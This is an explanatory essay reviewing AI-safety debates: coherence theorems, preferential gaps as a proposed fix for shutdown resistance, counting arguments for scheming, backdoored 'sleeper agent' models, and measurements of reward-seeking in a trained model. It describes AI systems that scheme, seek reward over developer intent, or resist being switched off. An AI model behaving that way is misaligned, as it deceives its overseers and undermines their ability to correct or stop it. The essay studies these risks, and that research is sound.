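A later commenter on Shah's post objected that training would remove strange preferences over whole histories, since reinforcement learning penalises strategies that run in circles. Another replied that the argument needs both a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes and a demonstration of what follows if it does. The theorems had not supplied that reason, though training may well do so. The assumption that the AI cares about outcomes is what Lakatos called a hidden lemma, and people could argue about it directly once the example of the twitching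 robot had exposed it.

### What the cited theorems establish

Shah had accepted for the sake of argument that the theorems support the first premise. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, denied that they do in *There are no coherence theorems*. He compared the premise with each of the results that people usually cite.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of the premise |
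|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It does not concern dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | The same for other axioms, with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences | It does not concern dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation of this type | It does not concern dominated strategies |
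| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell an agent bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them wrongly | They constrain beliefs but not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It constrains beliefs but not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

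The four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern apply to an agent's preferences over options, which may be gambles. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

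Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro, who had overlooked completeness and so treated the absence of cycles as transitivity. For example, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and has no view on how A compares with C, it has no cycle that a trader could exploit, but its preferences are not transitive.

### The egg and the album

Completeness requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argued that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, and that one can tell the two cases apart by making one option slightly better. This was a reply to the thought that completeness can seem trivial because an agent faced with two options has to do something.

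Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will choose the first if it gains an eleventh bill. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She isn't indifferent, because the extra dollar would then have made her choose the egg. An agent with even one preferential gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

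Supporting the first premise therefore requires showing that an agent with a gap is liable to lose out. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent in 1997. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has gaps between A and B and between A− and B. It knows that two offers are coming.

1. The agent has A and can keep it or swap it for B. It has no preference, so it may swap.
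2. The agent now has B and can keep it or swap it for A−. It has no preference here either, so it may swap again.
3. It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A, which it prefers.

The agent's preferences permit these swaps but do not require them, unlike in the circle of fruit, where they required every swap. Thornley proposed that an agent with gaps follow a simple policy of never choosing an option it considers strictly worse than one it previously turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. It has no preference between those two, so refusing does not leave it with something it likes less.

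He also argued that the policy never forces the agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The policy could force this only if every option it allowed were worse than one it ruled out. By transitivity, every available option would then be worse than something the agent had turned down earlier. But an agent that foresaw this would not have made the earlier swap.

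Johan Gustafsson, another philosopher, had published a stronger version of the money pump in 2022, in which rationality compels each step. It relies on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Thornley's policy takes account of options that are already gone, so it is irrational under that principle. Thornley replied that people making the AI argument must also show that advanced AI will actually ignore its past options. He argued that an AI has good reason to consider them if doing so would help it avoid losses.

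### Repairs to the escape policy

Commenters also found problems with the policy. One described an agent that turns down X for a better gamble, loses the gamble, and is then offered something slightly worse than X but better than what it now has. Under the policy as first worded, the agent would absurdly have to refuse. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option. This is a small case of lemma-incorporation, because the new condition comes directly from what went wrong in the counterexample.

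Another commenter challenged the assumption of transitivity with an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it picks C, someone can charge it a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. An agent that foresees these trades will pick A. The commenter pointed out that the agent would even pay a cent to take A at once and avoid the later offers, though it sometimes picks C when no offers will follow. Thornley was inclined to call that behaviour irrational but noted that it is not dominated. He also said he had become less sure that advanced AI would know its future trades, and without that assumption the money pump seems to work.

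The policy as worded also fails in some cases because it considers only options the agent turned down earlier. Suppose the agent has A (the egg), can swap it for B (the album), and can then swap B for A+ (the egg plus a dollar). The policy doesn't require the agent to start trading, so the agent could keep A and miss a free dollar. To avoid this, it also has to compare whole plans in advance and reject any plan that another one beats. It can do this without ranking the egg against the album, so the example is a reason to restate the policy but doesn't make completeness any less doubtful.

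### The dispute in the comments

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that the title was "just straightforwardly wrong". He argued that coherence theorems exist because the cited results are theorems and concern coherence. He compared Thornley to someone who finds exceptions to Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of ranked voting, and announces that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Habryka used "coherence theorems" loosely, to mean any theorems relevant to whether agents are coherent.

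Thornley answered that people could use "coherence theorem" however they liked. None of the cited results is one if the phrase means a theorem that establishes the first premise. Under a looser definition, coherence theorems exist but don't support the argument. Habryka was right that the title invites misreading, but using his definition to defend the argument is like monster-barring, because it keeps the sentence "there are coherence theorems" true by changing what counts as a coherence theorem.

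The earlier texts help settle what people had meant. Omohundro wrote that an agent that avoids vulnerabilities must have preferences that a utility function can represent. Yudkowsky wrote that if we cannot see your behaviour as fitting expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". Both are close to the first premise. But an older reference page that Thornley quotes defines coherence theorems more loosely, as results according to which beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way or else suffer some penalty. Habryka therefore did not invent this looser meaning to escape an objection.

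Another comment objected that almost nobody Thornley cited held so strong a view. It was apparently also Habryka's, since another participant addressed both remarks to the same person. One can easily imagine a very powerful AI that is coherent except about one trivial matter that never comes up. Grace, for instance, had written that the bad choices occur "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". Thornley apologised for being unclear and said he was attacking the *weak* claim that every agent that is not an expected utility maximizer would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An agent with gaps that follows his policy would not do so in any situation, even in principle. The straw man charge therefore fails against the restated claim, though readers of the original post could reasonably have missed that this was his target.

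Charlie Steiner replied that an agent that remembers what it turned down and acts accordingly will look from the outside as though it always had complete preferences. Lucius Bushnaq later developed the point, arguing that decision theory concerns only what an agent does. This is monster-adjusting, since it reinterprets the agent with gaps as an expected utility maximizer. Thornley objected that the argument is supposed to *predict* behaviour. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it enjoys the sequence of trades. Nobody can say whether it will stop without first deciding what its preferences are about. Once that is decided, an observer can see a gap in its choices. If preferences can instead cover whole histories, every agent counts as coherent, including Shah's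 twitching robot.

Yudkowsky offered to complete the proof himself. Whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped the money pump, and he did not expect the agent to object. Thornley replied that an agent following his policy would object. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of something powerful that neither maximized expected utility nor made dominated choices, and compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which has no preferences to violate. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He instead offered an arbitrarily powerful agent with the egg-and-album preferences. Yudkowsky reasonably asked what this agent would do in particular circumstances, but he did not identify a dominated choice that it would make.

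Habryka had also asked for a realistic system with incomplete preferences. The commenter Nuno suggested an AI that would need too many resources to compare everything, one that imitates humans and inherits the gaps in their preferences, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations. None of these systems existed, but they are at least as concrete as most agents in the debate.

### Was the missing assumption harmless?

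On the Effective Altruism Forum, Shah gave Thornley a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said did not exist. It shows that if an agent has a fixed price for moving between any two possible worlds, and cannot lose money through a series of moves that ends where it began, then its preferences among three worlds cannot form a cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only cycles. Shah agreed that there were no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition. He thought the mistake was minor, because anyone putting a theorem into English leaves out some of its assumptions, and in 2018 he had already criticised the assumption that an AI has preferences.

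About a year after the original post, Thornley explained why he disagreed. He and Shah both accept that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximize expected utility or risk domination. But completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms that the argument is supposed to show advanced AI will satisfy. Thornley is right that this condition is too important to leave out of a summary. The omission still mattered after Shah's earlier criticism, because people kept citing the theorems without the condition.

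Among those who disagreed with Thornley, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, came closest to conceding the point. He thought some of Thornley's arguments were wrong but agreed that none of the classic theorems shows, in any non-trivial sense, that a powerful agent must be an expected utility maximizer. He wrote that proving such a theorem would first require a good mathematical definition of a powerful agent.

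Wentworth also sketched an argument that anyone who avoids domination across several possible worlds behaves as if assigning probabilities to them. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which you can bet $1 on heads or tails in a coin flip, or pass, and a winning bet pays $3. Passing is not dominated, because each bet loses money if the coin lands the other way. But no probability of heads makes passing the best choice. If heads has probability p, betting on heads gains 3p − 1 dollars on average and betting on tails gains 2 − 3p. These add up to 1, so at least one bet gains 50 cents or more on average. The argument works with an added assumption, which the commenter identified, that you may also choose your bet at random. Picking heads or tails with equal chances then gains an average of 50 cents however the coin lands, which dominates passing.

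The same commenter then sketched a proof for agents that are only approximately undominated. Wentworth had just said that he knew of no theorems about approximate coherence and that the question was on his to-do list. This is the best example of lemma-incorporation in the dispute, because the counterexample exposed a hidden assumption and the commenter then used that assumption to make progress on an open question.

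### Committees and toy worlds

Wentworth at first defended incomplete preferences. In "Why Subagents?" he modelled an agent with such preferences as a committee that trades only when it strictly prefers the new option. According to Thornley, this policy avoids the pump that ends in A− but misses the free dollar in A+. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued against incomplete preferences in "Why Not Subagents?". Suppose each committee member can veto any trade. One available trade helps the first member a lot and hurts the second a little, and another does the reverse. Each trade is vetoed, although both members would gain if the two trades were made together. Wentworth and Lorell argued that the members therefore have reason to make deals in advance, and that enough deals would give the committee complete preferences.

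Sami Petersen answered that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose among whole plans and never end up with a dominated result. The committee example supports his position as much as Wentworth and Lorell's. It shows that deciding trade by trade is wasteful, but an agent that can plan would accept the pair of trades without ever ranking the egg against the album. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger when the agent cannot foresee its trades, and Thornley himself had come to doubt that advanced AI could foresee them.

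The pair later published a toy coherence theorem for a world without chance, in which the agent cares only about the final state. Suppose the agent steers to A when it could reach B, and from another position steers to B when it could reach A. No utility function that values A and B differently can explain both choices. Shah's construction fails here because it assigns utility to actions and histories rather than final states. The assumption he exposed is now an explicit condition of the theorem. Whether real AI systems will meet that condition depends on how people train them.

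### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

If every capable agent must end up with complete preferences, there is little point in designing one without them. Thornley suspects that this is why safety researchers had not seriously considered incomplete preferences as a solution to the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that does not resist being switched off. He proposed this solution in February 2024.

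Suppose a factory robot wants to make as many widgets as possible. It will make 50 if it runs until midnight but only 10 if someone switches it off at noon, so it has a reason to disable the switch. If it were instead indifferent between those two outcomes, one extra widget by midnight would be enough to make it prefer running until midnight. Thornley proposes training the agent to have a preferential gap between any two futures in which it runs for different lengths of time, and ordinary preferences between futures of the same length. The robot would still prefer ten widgets to eight if it stopped at noon either way. But no number of extra widgets would make it prefer midnight to noon, so it would have no reason to give up widgets to keep itself running.

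The gap in the agent's preferences has to last, but the escape policy may slowly close it. Once the agent turns down an option, it must refuse everything worse from then on, so it begins to act as if it ranked options it had never compared. In the original thread, one commenter accepted that after a wide enough variety of choices, an agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen. Thornley and several colleagues ran a first test in 2024 with simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds. They reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing the same running time. The agents learned to vary their running time almost at random and still collected coins effectively. This shows that very simple systems can be trained to behave this way, but not that the behavior would last in a capable one.

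Making completeness an explicit condition was therefore productive by Lakatos's standard, because it led to a new design and a testable claim, whereas monster-barring would have left people arguing about the word "coherence". It did not show that future AI will have incomplete preferences. Thornley grants that AI trained in the standard way may still maximize expected utility, and he warns that an agent that doesn't can still be dangerous.

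Researchers have since begun to measure how coherent actual models are. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. Larger models answered more consistently, with fewer cycles, and their preferences over gambles came closer to expected utility. This gives some support to Grace's view that coherence increases with capability. But the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, and an agent with incomplete preferences would also pick one if it had to, so the results don't show whether the models' preferences are complete. Testing that would require finding pairs on which a model is undecided, improving one option slightly, and checking whether the model is still undecided.

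## The counting argument that trained AI will scheme

An AI with perfectly coherent preferences would still be harmless if it preferred the right things, so the goals that training produces matter a great deal. One feared outcome is scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training as a means to goals its developers did not intend. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined the reasons for expecting this in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He thought some version of a counting argument lay behind most of the other arguments for it that he knew.

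Developers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its score. Many different networks would get the same high score, and the argument tries to say which of them training will find. Carlsmith's strict version runs as follows:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well.
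2. A schemer can score well with almost any goal that extends beyond the current training task, because scoring well helps it pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models that don't scheme.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith explained this version but did not endorse it. He preferred a hazy version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well in training. Scheming therefore deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admitted that this argument was "not especially principled". He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained by ordinary methods.

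### The parody about addition

In February 2024 two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied with a parody of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their parody is about overfitting, which is when a network matches its training examples but fails on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to handle new examples correctly, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything on them. By the parody's reasoning, more possible networks overfit than handle new examples correctly, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

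People once believed this, and a popular 2006 textbook illustrates the worry with curves drawn through a set of points. Infinitely many curves pass through all the points, but almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point.

Belrose and Pope applied the parody to a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network saw only 992 problems in training. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, and the fraction of these that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. If every assignment were equally likely, the network would have had essentially no chance of learning to add, but it did well on problems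 it had not seen.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues had shown that real networks can represent the bad functions. They deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. So ordinary training finds a good solution even though there are many bad ones nearby.

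Generalization has limits, and a commenter mentioned a study in which GPT-3, trained to multiply small numbers, failed on larger ones. But the parody implies failure even on new problems of the same size, which is plainly wrong. The parody is therefore a good counterexample to the form of the strict argument, since its premises are true and its conclusion is false. It leaves open whether AI will scheme for some other reason.

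### The principle of indifference

Both arguments go from the premise that there are more networks of a certain type to the conclusion that training will probably produce one of that type. Belrose and Pope trace this step to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them.

They argue that the principle works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. If we describe a die by its exact orientation instead, the principle makes all orientations equally likely, but dice almost never come to rest on a corner. If we consider only whether an event happens or not, the principle gives any event a probability of 50%. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and the principle includes no rule for dividing them.

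The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. This might rescue the counting argument if an AI had a "goal slot", a separate component that holds its goal and drives everything it does, because one could then count possible goals instead of possible behaviours. Belrose and Pope also reject this picture. They think a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that people then describe some of these habits as pursuing a goal.

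They add that even a system that searches for plans need not pursue the objective inside it. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests many plans and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more searching, the planner might find odd plans that happen to fool the second network, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but it would not start devising clever strategies to avoid lawsuits.

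John Wentworth, who also took part in the dispute over coherence, thought Belrose and Pope's view of goals was mostly true of language models and false of humans. Humans are a problem for this view because they form explicit goals and sometimes hide them. Carlsmith gave the simpler example of someone who buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York.

### Simplicity and the 0.1% estimate

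A related argument is that training favours simple models, and that schemers can be simpler because almost any goal can motivate scheming, including one with a very short description. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions", then calling schemers simple just repeats that they are likely. They offer another parody, in which an overfitted network is simpler because it can give the same answer to every new problem. This parody is weaker than the first because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a network that fits the training data and then switches to a constant answer has to do two different things, which does not seem simple.

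Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". The parody can't justify so low a number. If we have no reason to treat possible models as equally likely, we can't count them to show that scheming is either likely or rare. As positive evidence, Belrose and Pope noted that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. They also argued that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. These considerations are relevant, but the post gave them only a few lines and left the details for later. Commenters reasonably asked how anyone could be 99.9% confident about AI systems that nobody had yet designed.

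### Carlsmith's restaurants

Carlsmith welcomed the post and defended the hazy argument in the comments. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, Carlsmith thinks we should put substantial probability on a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose Bob had earlier chosen among 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing. Counting would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this mistake should change our view of his dinner much. Likewise, the fact that counting wrongly predicts overfitting need not be strong evidence about scheming.

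The analogy has two weaknesses. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people there eat Chinese food, so the count is evidence about what a random resident likes. The number of possible goals has no similar connection to which goals gradient descent tends to produce. The analogy also pairs two largely unrelated subjects, golf and dinner, whereas overfitting and scheming both concern how a network will behave outside its training examples.

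Carlsmith's better point was that, to use the absence of overfitting as evidence against scheming, the critics would have to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether schemers lack it. He also noted that the post had not addressed two arguments in his report about the path training takes. In one, a model picks up a goal early in training and only later realises that scoring well would serve that goal.

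He defended the same hazy version of the argument that he had stated in 2023, along with its weakness, so his defence was not a retreat. But the claim that scheming deserves "substantial weight" is very hard to refute, and it does little to help a reader choose between a probability of 5% and one of 50%.

### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected more strongly. He granted that some people might make the argument Belrose and Pope had attacked, but said it wasn't his. In his view, they should have counted all the programs that produce a behaviour, including those containing code that does nothing. A simple behaviour needs few instructions, which leaves more room for such code, so more programs produce it.

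Suppose, for example, that every program is a string of 20 bits and that all strings are equally likely. A rule for addition takes 8 bits and the other 12 do nothing, so 2^12, or 4,096, strings add correctly using the rule. Storing the training answers in a table takes 18 bits, and the last 2 determine what the program does with new problems, which gives four strings that each behave differently. Overfitting therefore accounts for four of the five possible behaviours but only 4 of the 4,100 strings. It would take more than 1,024 separate tables to make overfitting more likely than the rule.

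This repair explains why the parody fails, whereas an exception for overfitting would not. It is a good example of lemma-incorporation because Hubinger replaced the broken step, which assumed that all behaviours are equally likely, with an explicit assumption about programs.

He then applied the same count to scheming. Suppose that an aligned goal takes 10 bits, so that 1,024 strings contain it, and that a schemer takes 8 bits to encode "pursue the following long-term goal" plus 6 bits to specify one of 64 goals. Each particular schemer then takes 14 bits and has only 64 strings, but the 64 schemers together have 4,096, four times as many as the aligned model. If the opening instruction took 12 bits instead of 8, the schemers together would have fewer strings than the aligned model.

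| Bits needed to say "pursue the following long-term goal" | Strings for each schemer | Strings for all 64 schemers | Strings for the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 |

The repaired argument therefore favors schemers only if specifying *some* long-term goal takes fewer bits than specifying the aligned one. Hubinger acknowledged that people could dispute this assumption. He also assumed that a model has a separate world model, search procedure and objective, which he called unrealistic. The repaired argument is valid, but nobody has measured the difference in bits that it depends on.

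One of the post's authors replied that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than choosing among programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he could easily adapt the calculation to programs of a fixed size and that his conclusions usually still held after such changes. The author asked for an example.

They also disagreed about whether Hubinger was still using a principle of indifference, since his method strongly favours short programs. He replied that it treats every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leads to the preference for short programs. Both descriptions are accurate, because equal probabilities for strings produce unequal probabilities for behaviours. This supports Belrose and Pope's complaint that the result depends on what one counts. But Hubinger had a reason to count programs, since doing so correctly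 predicts that networks generalize and counting behaviours does not.

### What Hubinger had meant before

Hubinger said that the counting arguments he liked had always been about the settings of a network's parameters, not its behaviours. Critics doubted this and pointed to his earlier talk, "How likely is deceptive alignment?", in which he compared three types of well-behaved model to Jesus Christ, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who follows them as the Bible records them; and Blaise Pascal, who obeys because he has calculated that it pays. He said that there was essentially only one Christ and more than one Luther. Counting parameter settings would have given a great many Christs, because many settings produce the same behaviour.

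The talk also supports Hubinger. He introduced the comparison as a way to think about simplicity, and asked how many bits it takes to pick out the desired model. Counting bits already gives more weight to simple models. He probably had the weighted argument in mind but explained it with a picture that suggested the unweighted one. So this was not monster-barring, but listeners who took the picture literally came away with the argument that the parody refutes.

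Hubinger conceded a different point. He had written that his *Sleeper Agents* experiments "empirically disprove" the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning. His team had trained models to misbehave in certain circumstances, and later safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the larger models. A critic replied that removing a behaviour that researchers have trained in is different from preventing one from arising on its own. Hubinger agreed that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the results the best evidence available.

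### Whether counting still does any work

The debate resumed when LessWrong reviewed the post. One reviewer disliked much of it but thought its point about overfitting was important enough that the post might deserve a "very grudging +9", the highest rating. The reviewer also asked what a correct counting argument would look like.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. In terms of counting, "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness". Neither description implies that networks should overfit. Byrnes added that if an AI is capable of scheming, almost any goal is compatible with good performance in training, because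 scheming would serve that goal. The reviewer lowered the rating to +1 and publicly credited Byrnes's comment.

Byrnes also conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver must keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts somewhat against scheming. He thought the counting argument provides negligible evidence if an AI cannot scheme, and he was unsure whether it was a good way to think about the best language models of the time.

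The reviewer kept one objection. In a lottery, we can infer from the number of losing tickets that ours will probably lose, because every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%, even though most possible values are not. The reviewer asked what counting adds once we have weighted the possibilities by simplicity. Another user answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probability.

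The 20-bit example suggests that the reviewer was mostly right. Counting matters somewhat, since each schemer is less likely than the aligned model and schemers can be more likely overall only because there are many of them. But both rows of the table have 64 schemers, and which outcome is more likely changes with the length of the opening instruction. The result depends on the weights, and learning about them requires studying how networks are trained.

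The reviewer also gave an example from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin's position varied in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to seek the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replied that such an agent is far too simple to scheme.

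### Turner's essay and the dispute of May 2026

On 5 March 2024 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had commented on a draft of Belrose and Pope's post, published "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong". He used the same parody but put less emphasis on the principle of indifference. Like Hubinger, he thought the mistake was counting functions instead of the many parameter settings that produce each one. He doubted that anyone could do the corrected count. It would require estimating how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, and researchers who study generalization full-time can't yet do this even for much simpler questions.

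Turner claimed that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that a language model will scheme after ordinary pretraining and light training on human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and said he was not arguing that alignment is easy. This is honest exception-barring, because he stated the exception in advance. His claim also leaves out the systems that worry Carlsmith most, which are goal-directed models trained on long and varied tasks.

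In the essay, Turner also rejected some of his own earlier work. He had written two papers showing that most optimal policies tend to seek power, and he now described them as irrelevant counting arguments. He thought the field had wrongly assumed that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, produces systems that *want* reward. He said he had lost thousands of hours to this assumption, and that nobody had ever trained a system that intentionally sought to maximize its reward.

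In May 2026 a LessWrong post called "Counting Arguments in AI Safety" revived the dispute with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone says how the chord is chosen, and the post argued that the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

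A commenter answered that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of dividing them up. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter then asked whether the author would accept a bet that paid a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spared humanity and cost one cent if it did not, reasoning that anyone who would take the bet must have some view of the odds. The author agreed, but compared friendliness to legs. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily because they are useful. We don't know how easily training could produce friendliness, but we can't find out by counting the alternatives. The author also conceded that counting arguments provide *some* evidence, which made this objection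 weaker than Belrose and Pope's.

### Measuring what training selects

Researchers can now study some of these questions directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The model's ordinary behaviour can't show which, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

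They therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
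|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both cases. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely on average to side with the grader during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

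This comes close to a counterexample to Turner's claim that nobody had trained a system to seek reward. It is also a problem for Belrose and Pope's suggestion that we can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data, since a reward-seeker and a faithful model can produce the same data. But it does not show scheming, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and only the second could be scheming.

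*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a toy model to argue that varied training encourages reward-seeking. If a model gets 1,000 rounds of training spread evenly over 100 types of task, a habit that helps with one type gets 10 rounds of reinforcement, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000. At most, a counting argument could be used to estimate how likely reward-seeking is at the start of training. In the toy model, it can start out very unlikely and still win out over narrower habits if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

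*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose 20% of a model's answers begin by restating the question, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. Average success is 44% and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.44 × 0.20 = 0.032. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their success, the trait rises by 0.032 / 0.44, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%. This happens even if restating the question only accompanies better answers and doesn't improve them. In a first test on a small artificial system, traits became more common if they were correlated with reward and less common if they were negatively correlated with it.

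The equation also helps explain when reward-seeking should displace faithful behaviour. If both always earn the same reward, the covariance between reward-seeking and success is zero, and selection favours neither. When a grader mistakenly rewards something the developers did not want, reward-seeking answers earn more and should spread. Developers can measure how often graders make such mistakes.

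## The dispute over whether language models refuted the fear of misread wishes

A grader that rewards the wrong thing is a recent version of the older problem of telling a powerful machine what to do without leaving out something important. Before language models, writers on AI risk often explained this problem with stories about wishes that go wrong. By 2023, people were giving language models instructions in ordinary English, and the models usually did what their users meant. Some readers concluded that the stories had been mistaken, but the people who told them replied that the stories were never about misunderstanding.

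### The Outcome Pump and the smiling machine

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes chosen outcomes more likely by resetting time when they fail to occur. If it resets 99% of the futures where a coin lands heads and 1% of those where it lands tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The device doesn't accept English, so you identify her with a photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

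Suppose an ordinary rescue is 1,000 times as likely as an explosion but leaves her closer to the building. If the device keeps one rescue in a million and one explosion in a hundred, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. You could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. You would also mind, though less than her death, if she were badly burned or the family dog died. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

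Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" answered people who thought that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what we meant. Bensinger agreed that it would know, but argued that its programmers would have given it goals before they or the machine fully understood human values, and that it would keep pursuing those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of a machine whose goal is to make us smile. The machine might paralyse our faces into permanent grins even if it understood that its programmers had wanted something else, because its goal would still be to make us smile.

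Readers can find three different claims in these texts:

1. The comprehension claim is that a machine will not understand what people want.
2. The specification claim is that people cannot write down what they want in a form that a machine can use.
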